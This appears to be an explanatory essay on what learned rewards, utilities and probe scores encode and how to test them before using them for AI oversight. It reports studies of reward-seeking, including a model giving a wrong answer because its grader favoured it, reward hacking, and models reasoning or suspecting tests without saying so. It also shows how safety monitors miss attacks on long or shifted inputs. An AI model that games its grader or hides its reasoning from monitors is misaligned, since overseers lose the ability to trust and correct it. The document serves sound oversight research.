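These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model's honesty depend on what it thinks its grader rewards. They don't refute Turner's account of the mechanism, and they only partly contradict his prediction. He calls a system a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. In one transcript, which the researchers chose as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number and the model gave an even one because a grader's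 settings favoured it. But on tests designed to bring out such behaviour, the checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only about 40% of cases. Højmark and colleagues' definition also includes models that please the grader to protect some other goal. The trend comes from a single training run and mostly short coding tasks, so it doesn't show how strongly released models seek reward.

### Is a negative reward painful?

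It is tempting to read a positive reward as pleasure and a negative one as pain. In tasks of fixed length, the sign of the reward can't support this reading. Suppose every task lasts ten steps, and one policy averages −1 per step while another averages −0.6. Their totals are −10 and −6. Adding 2 to every reward changes the totals to 10 and 14. The difference is still 4, and the same policy is still better. In general, adding *c* to each reward changes the return of every policy by

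*c*(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹)

This amount doesn't depend on the actions, so it doesn't change any preference between policies. Someone who counted negative rewards as pain would conclude that the first version of the training was cruel and the second pleasant, although both favour the same behaviour.

The constant does matter if the system can end the task early, as with the agents in the grid. The sign of the reward for each step then shows whether another step raises or lowers the total reward compared with stopping, but a programmer may choose −1 per step just to make a robot finish sooner.

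Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, raised this problem of the added constant and proposed using the prediction error instead:

happiness = *r* + γV̂(new situation) − V̂(old situation)

V̂ is the agent's own estimate of future reward. Suppose the robot that turns right 60% of the time at the junction has correct estimates, 3.5 at the junction and 5 in the corridor. Turning right brings no immediate reward but gives a happiness of 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 3.5 = 1.0. Turning left brings a reward of 2 but gives a happiness of 2 − 3.5 = −1.5, because the reward is lower than the estimate at the junction. In a task without end, adding *d* to every reward eventually raises every estimate by *d*/(1 − γ), which cancels the effect of the added reward and leaves happiness unchanged. Multiplying the rewards by a positive number changes the size of the happiness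 but not its sign.

Daswani and Leike acknowledge several limits:

- An agent that knows its environment perfectly has an average happiness of zero, whether its rewards are high or low.
- A pessimistic agent can be happy all the time. Suppose it receives −1 at every step, expects −20 from every situation and never learns. With γ = 0.9, its happiness is −1 − 18 + 20 = 1 at each step.
- The amounts aren't comparable between agents, since they depend on the scale of each agent's rewards.
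- The evidence from people is inconclusive. In data from a smartphone game with 18,420 players, the average correlation with reported happiness was 0.56 for this definition and 0.59 for accumulated reward. Expected rewards in the game were close to zero, so the two accounts made similar predictions.

The definition also needs an estimate V̂, which a critic would provide, but many language models now train without one. When there is a critic, it is usually a separate network that developers discard after training. Daswani and Leike set aside whether an agent experiences anything. Their definition solves the problem of the added constant, but it doesn't establish that the result measures welfare.

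### When choices define a utility

The other approach ignores the training reward and starts from choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent's choices between gambles define a utility if they meet four conditions. Take the person who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who prefers coffee to tea and tea to water also prefers coffee to water.
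- *Continuity*: some gamble between coffee and water is exactly as good as tea.
- *Independence*: mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't reverse the preference. A half chance of coffee, otherwise water, must beat a half chance of tea, otherwise water.

The utilities then follow from the choices. If coffee is set at 1 and water at 0, tea's utility is 0.6 because a gamble with a 60% chance of coffee and a 40% chance of water is exactly as good as tea. The utility of any gamble is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

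Completeness and transitivity are enough to rank a finite list of outcomes, but any numbers in the right order would represent that ranking, so the sizes of the gaps between them mean nothing without the other two conditions. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) emphasises that a language model's design doesn't guarantee that it meets conditions of this kind, so researchers have to test for them. Even a model that passed every test might not pursue anything, since a printed table of answers could also meet all four conditions.

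### Fitting a utility to a language model

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this framework to 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and allowed it to answer only "A" or "B". For most experiments, they asked each question ten times and averaged over both orders of the options.

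Models don't always give the same answer, so the researchers fitted a random-utility model, in which each outcome's utility varies around a mean μ with a variance σ². The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time. Adding a constant to all the means changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

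The unit of utility here comes from how inconsistent the model's answers are, not from choices between gambles. A large gap between two outcomes therefore means that the model nearly always picks the same one, but it may do so without a strong preference, just as a shopper might always take the left of two identical tins.

The answers formed a coherent ranking, especially in more capable models. In those models, the fitted utilities were better at predicting choices that the researchers had left out of the fit. Preference cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*, fell below 1% of sampled triples in the largest models, compared with the 25% that random answers would produce. The utility of a gamble also came closer to the average utility of its outcomes as models became more capable. Probes could predict the utilities from the larger models' internal activity.

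The data show that the models answer these questions as if they used one ranking. Mazeika and colleagues go further than this evidence when they conclude that value systems have emerged in the models "in a meaningful sense". The ranking could reflect goals that guide the model's actions or a learned sense of which answer sounds better, and either would produce few cycles in the model's choices.

### Ten lives for one

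The most widely discussed result was a set of exchange rates between lives. The researchers asked about different numbers of people from different countries and fitted a curve for each country:

U(N) = *a* ln N + *b*

Two groups are worth the same where their curves give the same utility. From this, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. GPT-4o also seemed to value its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. People often repeat the finding as a plain statement about the model's values. Arctotherium's *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*, which used a similar method, describes the original result as GPT-4o valuing Nigerian lives about 20 times as much as American ones.

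Suppose that two countries have the same *a*. The exchange rate is then e raised to the power of the gap in *b* divided by *a*. A rate of ten requires a gap of 2.30 if *a* is 1, but only 0.46 if *a* is 0.2. When the noise in a comparison has a standard deviation of 1, the model with the larger gap would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time, and the other model would do so only 68% of the time. The same exchange rate can therefore come from a strong bias, or from a slight one in a model whose choices depend little on the number of lives. To tell which, a reader needs both constants or the direct comparisons between one life and ten.

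### Wording, order and the option of indifference

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) repeated the test on GPT-4o with an option to express no preference, and the model then valued lives equally across countries. They also gave five models 180 opinion-survey questions and varied only the format, by reversing the order of the answer options or asking for a number instead of the full text. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data.

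The neutral option doesn't show that the original pattern was noise, because a model with no preference would split its forced choices evenly once the researchers averaged over both orders of the options. The model could have a slight leaning that appears only when it has to choose, or it could have learned that "equal" is the proper answer. If the leaning were only a tie-break, it should disappear as soon as one side offered more lives, so a true exchange rate of ten lives to one would need another explanation. But a person who chose only when forced would object to the claim that they would trade ten lives for one, and the same caution applies to the model.

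Mazeika and colleagues tested other changes in wording and found that the utilities correlated highly across seven languages, different labels for the options, rephrased questions, and prompts full of unrelated computer code. This is good evidence that the overall ranking is stable, but weaker evidence that the exchange rates are, because a correlation over outcomes as different as a kayak and an asteroid impact can stay high even when closely ranked outcomes change places.

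They also interpret order effects as a way of expressing indifference. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to choose "A" in both orders, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to choose "B". Counting such answers as 50–50 improved the predictions of new choices, which supports treating these outcomes as close in utility. A model could still have a weak preference that its habit of picking one letter hides.

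The wording of the question may matter more. It describes the options as observations about the state of the world, so a model could take it as asking which piece of news it would rather hear. One critic reworded the question to avoid this, reran the exchange-rate experiments, and found that GPT-4o's preferences between nationalities and between religions became much weaker. Mazeika reported that letting models reason before answering also brought the rates much closer to 1. In other choice tasks, Cook, Modig and colleagues, in *What Do LLMs Want?*, found that presenting a decision as a currency exchange instead of a division of resources systematically shifted the models' choices. An exchange rate therefore describes a model's answers to a question asked in a particular way.

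### A utility that fits may not guide action

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the utilities predict more than choices between "A" and "B". They asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum a model would save from a fire. The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time, which shows that the ranking carries over to another format. The result was weaker for smaller models, and Llama 3.1 8B named its highest-utility option only 36.6% of the time. Even when a model's answer matches the ranking, the model is only stating a preference, and the test doesn't show that it would act on that preference.

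Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They first replicated the fit on seven newer models, where the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, translations and reports on technical failures as competition entries. The prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. That outcome came from the top third of the model's own ranking for one entry and from the bottom third for the other. Three language models compared the entries without knowing which outcome each would fund. The table also shows three comparisons that changed something else in the prompt.

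| First entry | Second entry | First entry judged better |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-utility outcome | Low-utility outcome | 51.2% |
| Appeal to make an effort | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer | "Skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is close to the 50% expected by chance, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. Larger gaps in utility didn't help, and neither did letting the models reason before writing their essays. The other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell. A very small effect is still possible, but if the utilities motivated the models at all, their effect was much smaller than that of a sentence asking for effort.

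The results for harmful outcomes, however, show that the quality of a model's work can depend on what the work will pay for. But Zhou and Ackerman picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid supporting, so the worse writing may reflect that training rather than the fitted ranking. They also didn't test the most capable models available, and they measured only one kind of behaviour, the quality of a short text.

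They conclude that misaligned preferences found in this way aren't necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for a writing assistant, but the risk depends on the job. Slama and colleagues (2026), whom they cite, found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. If a hospital asked a model to choose between patients, it would be asking for the kind of answer these utilities predict, and a biased answer could do harm even if the model didn't want any particular outcome.

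Even for such choices, a fit on one kind of question may not carry over to another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) tests this by giving models standard economic choice tasks and checking whether the resulting preferences are consistent with those inferred from strategic interactions. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) studied a related use, in which a model judges how much a customer would value different flights, flats or hotel rooms. It found that no single utility in dollars could account for the model's answers to several types of question. A travel company could therefore recommend a different flight depending on which type of question it used to fit the customer's utility.

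## How can one test what a learned quantity encodes before using it for oversight?

A score can be good enough for choosing between two answers but useless for estimating how often a system does harm, so an auditor has to start with how people intend to use it. Suppose a bank's chatbot answers questions about loans, and a probe on its internal activity gives each answer an "honesty score" between 0 and 1. The bank could use the score in at least five ways.

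| Use | What the score needs |
| --- | --- |
| Choose the more honest of two answers to one question | The right order within each question |
| Discard every answer below 0.5, whatever the question | A common zero across questions |
| Report that the monthly average rose from 0.6 to 0.7 | Equal intervals, so that each step of 0.1 means the same, and a common zero if the questions changed |
| Decide whether the expected harm justifies a human check | Calibrated probabilities on the bank's own traffic |
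| Report that the chatbot aims to deceive customers | Evidence from intervention, such as changing what the chatbot believes and watching what it does |

Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee the others. In the Poolwise experiment, the networks that ranked answers best within a prompt selected worse data across prompts. Calibration matters when the bank uses a score to decide whether an answer is worth checking. If a false answer costs £5,000 and a check costs £4, a 2% chance of falsehood justifies the check, since the expected loss is £100. At 0.05%, the expected loss is £2.50, which is less than the cost of the check. Even if the score were perfectly calibrated, the bank could not learn from it what the chatbot is aiming at.

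### Apply the invariances first

The easiest test needs no new data. The auditor lists the changes that leave the training loss the same, applies them, and checks whether the conclusion still holds.

Training a reward model only on comparisons between answers to the same prompt doesn't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's scores, so two models can agree on every comparison and still give very different raw scores. Suppose one model gives scores of 1 and 0 to two answers to prompt A, and 6 and 5 to two answers to prompt B. A second model gives the same answers 4 and 3 for A, and −2 and −3 for B. The correlation between the two lists is −0.93, which an auditor might report as disagreement about almost everything, although it comes entirely from the constants. Subtracting each prompt's average leaves scores of 0.5 and −0.5 for each prompt in both models, and the correlation becomes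 1.

The same exercise is useful for tools whose output looks more readable than a score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe another's internal activity in words, and a second copy to rebuild the activity from the description. The training mainly rewards accurate rebuilding. If both copies swapped the words "honest" and "dishonest", the rebuilt activity would be the same, but every description using either word would be wrong. Such a swap is unlikely because both copies start with the ordinary meanings, but the rebuilding loss doesn't penalize it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that training doesn't explicitly reward faithful explanations, and checked their case studies with other methods.

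A conclusion that holds under every listed change may still be false. The auditor also has to know how the developers trained the score, and a company that sells a score may not disclose that training.

### What different data can settle about a reward

In 2022, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues worked out many of the invariances of reward functions exactly for several kinds of data, assuming an unlimited supply. The table simplifies four results. In the last three rows, people's errors follow an exponential formula of the Bradley–Terry kind, with a known scale.

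| Data | What they leave open |
| --- | --- |
| The actions of a perfect expert | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| How often an error-prone expert takes each action | Potential shaping, and how a reward divides among chance outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole routes from one start | Potential shaping, and rewards for steps that no route includes |
| Comparisons of clips of different lengths | Only rewards for steps that can't happen |

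The last row is a reason to collect clips only if people judge a clip by the reward collected in it. If they also consider what would happen after the clip, the fit may produce an advantage or a value instead of a reward.

The ambiguity in the second row can become dangerous later. Suppose a robot falls into the river half the time when it crosses a weak bridge. One reward function gives 4 for reaching the far bank and 0 for falling in, and another gives the reverse. Crossing earns an average of 2 under both, so an expert with either reward would cross equally often, and no amount of data on the expert's choices could show which one the expert has. If someone then repairs the bridge, crossing earns 4 under the first function and 0 under the second. If a developer reuses the second function, the robot may avoid the safe bridge.

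Potential shaping, by contrast, stays harmless after the repair because it never changes which policies are best. So when the data don't determine part of a learned quantity, the developer has to ask whether the planned use depends on that part, and whether it would if the environment changed.

### EPIC: a distance that ignores shaping

Developers usually test a learned reward by training a policy on it and watching what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* that a good reward can fail this test because the training algorithm optimises it poorly, and that a bad reward can pass. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks A first, C second and B third. In the test, the agent correctly goes to A. If A later becomes unreachable, the agent goes to C, which the user likes least.

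They therefore compare reward functions directly, with a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). Its first stage removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with

C(R)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = R(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + average of [γR(*s*′, A, S′) − R(*s*, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen sample of steps, and converts it to a distance:

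D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change the distance, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

One example is a guard robot that is either at its post or away from it. One reward function gives 1 for every step that ends at the post. A second adds potential shaping to the first, with a potential of 10 at the post and 0 elsewhere. The discount is 0.9.

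| Step | First reward | Second reward | Either one after EPIC's first stage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Away to away | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Away to post | 1 | 10 | 0.5 |
| Post to away | 0 | −10 | −0.5 |
| Post to post | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the second row, the second reward averages 5 over steps that start away from the post, −5 over steps that start at it, and 0 overall. The adjusted reward is 10 + 0.9 × (−5) − 5 − 0.9 × 0 = 0.5. The EPIC distance between the original columns is 0, even though their correlation is 0.71 and they appear to reward different behaviors, one staying put and the other arriving.

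Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the damage from using the wrong reward. If R is the true reward, the best policy for the learned one loses at most

16K × ‖R‖ × D / (1 − γ)

of true return. ‖R‖ is the typical size of the true reward, and K is large if the policies often take steps that the sample rarely contains. For the guard, with an even sample of the four steps, K is 4 and ‖R‖ is 0.71, so the limit is about 450 times D. A guard that starts away from its post can earn at most 10 and at least 0. The theorem therefore rules out total failure only when the distance is below about 0.022. It is a real guarantee, but a developer who gets a distance of 0.1 has learned nothing from it about this robot.

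### STARC: a distance tied to what can happen

*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) objects to how that bound measures size. If someone shaped the guard's true reward with a potential of 1,000 at the post, the individual rewards would reach 901 and −1,000. The bound would then be almost a thousand times looser than for the unshaped reward, even though the guard could still gain or lose only 10.

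STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) is a family of distances that use the environment's actual transitions. One version adjusts the reward with the value function V of some fixed policy, such as one that acts at random:

*c*(R)(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = average over S′ of [R(*s*, *a*, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(*s*)

S′ now follows the real probabilities of what happens after action *a* in state *s*. The next steps are to divide *c*(R) by its own size *n*, which removes the scale, and to measure the distance between the two results:

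*d*(R₁, R₂) = *m*(*c*(R₁)/*n*(*c*(R₁)), *c*(R₂)/*n*(*c*(R₂)))

Several choices of *n* and *m* are possible. For the guard, where nothing happens by chance, *c* gives the same adjusted column as EPIC.

Skalse and colleagues prove that *d* is zero exactly when two rewards put all policies in the same order. If the learned reward ranks one policy at least as high as another, the true return lost by choosing it is at most

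U × (best possible return − worst possible return) × *d*

where U is a constant for the environment. There is also a matching lower bound on the worst case, so a large distance means that some choice of policy would go badly wrong. EPIC has no such lower bound. It can even give a positive distance to two rewards that rank policies identically in every environment.

They tested the distances on 49,152 pairs of random rewards in small artificial environments, and measured how well each distance predicted the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. The correlation was 0.78 for EPIC and 0.86 for a comparable STARC distance. Changing how EPIC measured size and distance cut its correlation to 0.05.

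STARC can miss a difference between rewards that matters only after the environment changes. While half of all crossings of the weak bridge end in the river, the two bridge rewards rank policies identically, so their STARC distance is 0. To detect the difference, the developer has to recompute the distance with the repaired bridge's probabilities. EPIC would distinguish the rewards before the repair because it treats the bank and the river as separate outcomes. However, it also requires the rewards of steps that never occurred in training, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward may be inaccurate for those steps. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses the related case in which the available sample contains few of the possible steps.

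Readers can also misread estimated distances between rewards. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues compared a reward with a shaped copy of itself. The true STARC distance was 0, but the estimate from samples was 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates for a random reward and the exact opposite reward were 1.38 and 1.71. The estimates ranked the rewards correctly but were far too high at the low end, probably because the method adds up absolute differences, so noise doesn't cancel out.

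A larger difficulty for oversight is that the comparison requires a trusted reward, which Gleave and colleagues say is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping learned rewards by the distances between them, since a large group is more likely to be right if several methods produced it. This is reasonable when the methods make different mistakes, but methods that all learned from the same labellers may agree only because they share the labellers' mistakes.

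### Train it again

If the data determine a score, retraining the model that produces it from new random starting parameters should lead to the same decisions. The bank could train ten honesty probes this way and have each flag the 5% of answers it scores lowest. If the probes flag nearly all the same answers, the starting parameters hardly matter. If two probes typically share only a third of their flags, most flags depend on chance, which then partly determines which answers an employee investigates.

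In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the internal activity of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model. They trained each probe with 100 random seeds. Picking the seed that did best on validation data, instead of a middling one, typically reduced the weighted error on test data by only 0.3 percentage points, while choosing a better probe design reduced it by 3.9 points. The best seed on the test data was often much better than the one they had picked, so a good validation result only partly predicted a good test result.

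Anyone who picks the best probe from many random seeds needs fresh data to measure it, because its high score is partly due to luck. Agreement between seeds is also weaker evidence than it looks, because probes trained on the same mislabelled answers will make the same mistakes. It helps to vary the training data and the type of probe as well.

### Check against truth from elsewhere

The bank can ask loan officers to check 500 of the chatbot's answers against the actual contracts. The labels used to test a score should not come from the process that trained it. For example, a process reward model trained on success rates would do well when tested on more success rates, even if the developers want it to measure correctness.

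The right statistic depends on how the learned quantity will be used. To choose between two answers, the bank needs the share of pairs that the quantity ranks correctly. To apply a threshold, it needs the rates of misses and false alarms at that threshold. To estimate expected harm, it needs a calibration table.

The cases that matter most can be rare in a test set, which makes a probe's miss rate on them uncertain. If the 500 answers include 30 dishonest ones and the probe catches all 30, its miss rate could still be almost 10%, because a probe with that miss rate would catch all 30 about 5% of the time. If it caught all of 300 dishonest answers, its miss rate could still be 1% by the same reasoning.

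People can label only what they can judge. A bank can check an interest rate that its chatbot quotes, but it can't easily check what the chatbot "had in mind", and a model that does research may soon produce arguments that no employee can follow. Good results on easy cases are evidence that the score works on hard ones only if it works the same way on both, and that has to be shown with other evidence.

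### Random labels and random networks

A flexible probe can predict a property correctly by learning the task itself, even if the network doesn't represent the property. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. Alongside probes that predict a word's part of speech from a network's activity, they trained the same kind of probe to predict a random label, which stayed the same every time the word appeared. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe can only predict them by memorising each word's label.

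Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on random labels. If a large probe gets 96% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, its selectivity is only 4 points, and the 96% is poor evidence about the network. If a simpler probe gets 95% and 70%, its selectivity is 25 points, so its result is better evidence about the network even though the probe is slightly less accurate. Hewitt and Liang found that several popular probes weren't very selective.

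The bank would have to design its own control. It could give each loan product a random label and see how well the probe predicts that label on new questions about the same products. Giving each answer an independent random label wouldn't work, because nothing could predict the labels of new answers. High accuracy on the product labels would show that the probe can easily learn facts about products. In that case, if honest answers were more common for mortgages than for credit cards in the training data, the "honesty score" might mostly measure whether an answer is about a mortgage.

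A second control keeps the labels and randomises the network. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues used this control to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. Some popular methods produced much the same map after the researchers replaced the network's learned parameters with random ones. Those maps mainly traced image features such as edges, and couldn't explain what the network had learned. Heap and colleagues' experiment on random language models used the same idea for sparse autoencoders.

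If the bank's probe is 88% accurate on the real chatbot and 85% accurate on a network of the same design with random weights, nearly all of its accuracy comes from the words of the question and answer, which even the random network passes on. The probe might still be a useful filter, but the bank couldn't describe it as measuring what the chatbot learned in training.

Passing both controls shows that the network has learned something that makes the property easy to predict. It doesn't show that the network uses that information, or that the information is about the property itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

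### Change one thing

To find out what a score responds to, the auditor has to change one possible cause and hold the others fixed. Tests of contrast-consistent search, a method that tries to find a model's knowledge without labels, did this by adding the words "Banana" and "Shed" or the invented opinions of Alice to the prompts.

Suppose the bank suspects that its honesty probe detects cautious wording. An employee takes 200 answers and adds "I'm not certain, but" to each, leaving the facts alone. In another set, she changes the facts but otherwise keeps the wording. If the first change moves the average score by 0.30 and the second by 0.05, the probe mostly measures cautious wording.

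To separate honesty from accuracy, the bank needs a different experiment. It can put a wrong interest rate into the documents the chatbot consults. A chatbot that repeats the wrong rate is inaccurate but not dishonest, so a score for honesty should stay high while a score for accuracy should fall. In other runs, the chatbot sees the correct rate and an instruction to quote a different one to the customer. If it complies, both scores should fall. A probe trained only on true answers and ordinary mistakes may not separate the two, because its training data includes no deliberate falsehoods.

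Researchers can also add the probe's direction to the network's activations and check whether the behaviour changes as expected from the probe's name. A large enough push in any direction can disrupt a model, so they need to compare the effect with pushes of the same size in random directions. To test claims about goals, they can change the model's information about the consequences of its actions, as Højmark and colleagues did by swapping the documents that described what a grader rewards.

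How much of this testing is necessary depends on the claim. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking, and that the company has built probes to detect it. If the bank wants an alarm, a signal that reliably accompanies cheating is enough, whatever it encodes. The title's claim that models "know" is stronger, because the signal could also reflect an unusual kind of task or the presence of exploitable tests. Experiments that vary those separately from the cheating would help to decide.

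These experiments test only the causes that somebody thought to vary, so an auditor who has ruled out caution, length and topic may still have missed another explanation.

### Test on shifted data

A score that has passed every test so far can still fail on the inputs it is used for. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts because training on long ones takes a lot of compute. They then tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens, which they made by combining short requests with large amounts of code. They also tested some of Google's language models as judges on the same prompts.

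| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as judge | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

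The linear probe looks somewhat worse than the selected probe on short prompts, but it is useless on long ones. It averages its score over all the tokens, and most tokens in a long prompt have nothing to do with the request. The selected probe instead uses the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, which largely fixed the problem without long training prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much. Flash-Lite's results show that using a whole language model as the judge doesn't guarantee success.

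A single summary figure would have hidden much of this. Kramár and colleagues use a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because attacks are rare. On this measure, the linear probe's error was only 6.2%. The rate of missed attacks alone would also have been misleading, because one probe missed none of the long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

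A few labelled examples from the new setting can help a lot. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* reports that 32 such examples raised a probe's average AUROC, the measure of ranking, from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97. But a test on shifted data covers only the shifts its designers included. No monitor in Kramár and colleagues' study did best on every kind of data, and their methods did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

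### When bad cases are rare

Developers often train and test monitors on sets where about half the cases are bad, because a realistic set would contain too few bad ones to learn from. Bad cases are rarer in use, so the same score means something different there, even if the monitor works just as well.

Suppose a score of 0.9 is calibrated on a set where half the cases are bad. Nine out of ten cases with that score are bad, so the score is nine times as common among bad cases as among harmless ones. It might occur in 18% of bad cases and 2% of harmless ones. If only one case in 1,000 is bad in real traffic, then out of 100,000 cases, 18 of the 100 bad ones and 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones would score 0.9. A case with that score would therefore have an 18/2,016 chance of being bad, or about 0.9%.

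The general rule uses odds, the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening:

new odds = old odds × (odds of a bad case in use / odds of a bad case in the test set)

In this example, the adjusted odds are 9 × (1/999)/1 = 0.009. For a case to have a 90% chance of being bad in real traffic, its original score would have to be about 0.9999. Few monitors have been tested on enough cases to show whether a score of 0.9999 is accurate.

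The correction assumes that bad cases and harmless cases each have the same score distribution as in the test set. This may be false if the bad cases in the test set were unusually blatant. Checking the assumption directly requires a lot of labeling, because a random sample of 100,000 cases would contain only about 100 bad ones. A more efficient method is to label many high-scoring cases and a smaller random share of the low-scoring ones, then weight each group by how common it is. Some low-scoring cases must be included because the missed bad cases are among them.

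The table applies the same arithmetic to published monitors, assuming that one case in 1,000 is bad. The first two rows cover "high-stakes" conversations, and the others short requests for help with cyberattacks.

| Monitor | Bad cases caught | Ordinary cases flagged | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes probe | 43% | 1% | 4% |
| Prompted Llama model with 70 billion parameters | 55% | 1% | 5% |
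| Gemini selected probe | 91% | 0.7% | 12% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 91% | 0.3% | 23% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.91 can still be unreliable. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary conversations, probes of this kind caught fewer than half of the high-stakes conversations, and 24 of every 25 alerts would be false.

The share of a monitor's alerts that are real also depends on which harmless requests it receives. Kramár and colleagues tested harmless questions about security, such as requests to explain a historical breach. The selected probe flagged 6.7% of these and the Flash judge flagged 14.1%. If a cybersecurity firm's staff asked only such questions, apart from one attack in every 1,000 requests, about 1.3% of the probe's alerts would be real, compared with 0.6% of the judge's. Both catch the same share of the attacks, so the probe is the better monitor for this firm, even though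 the judge is better for ordinary traffic.

A monitor can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. If a second system can easily check each alert, 23 false alarms for every attack found may be acceptable. The same monitor would be indefensible if every alert closed someone's account.

### Monitors in current use

Kramár and colleagues' findings informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini. Their study also supports combining monitors. In one arrangement, the system used only the probe's score for clear cases and sent the remaining 8% or so to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, though the uncertainty in these comparisons was large.

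Combining monitors helps only if they fail on different cases. If two monitors each miss 10% of attacks independently, and an alert from either one counts, together they miss 1%. If they miss the same attacks, they still miss 10%. Developers should measure the combined miss rate directly instead of multiplying the separate rates.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of language models, has recently turned towards monitoring. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that a model's answers and written reasoning may become less informative because more of its thinking happens without appearing in words. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.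 Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

One way to inspect a model's internal activity is Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' method of describing it in words. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers treated these descriptions as leads and looked for corroboration, for example by varying the prompts. An auditor who works this way can tolerate some wrong descriptions, because checking them takes time but keeps them out of the findings. A monitor that decides automatically whether to stop an action has no such check unless the developers build one.

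The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that many monitoring techniques are new and that their efficacy and limits are poorly understood. It also warns that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops. A test result from an older model is therefore weak evidence about a newer one, even when the monitor hasn't changed.

### Test again after training on the score

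Every test described here applies to a particular model on particular data. If developers then train the model to get better scores, they change the relationship they tested, and the score may come to measure something else.

Suppose half of the bank chatbot's answers have honesty scores above 0.8. Loan officers find that 90% of those answers and 40% of the rest are honest, so 65% of all answers are honest. The developers then train the chatbot to raise its score, and afterwards 95% of its answers score above 0.8. The officers check a new sample and find that only 67% of the high-scoring answers and 27% of the rest are honest, so the overall figure is still 65%. Anyone who still applied the old 90% figure to high-scoring answers would wrongly conclude that the chatbot had become much more honest.

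The bank could discover this only because it had new labels and an independent measure not used in training. Ordinary further training also changes the internal activity that a probe reads, even if nobody uses the probe's score as a reward.
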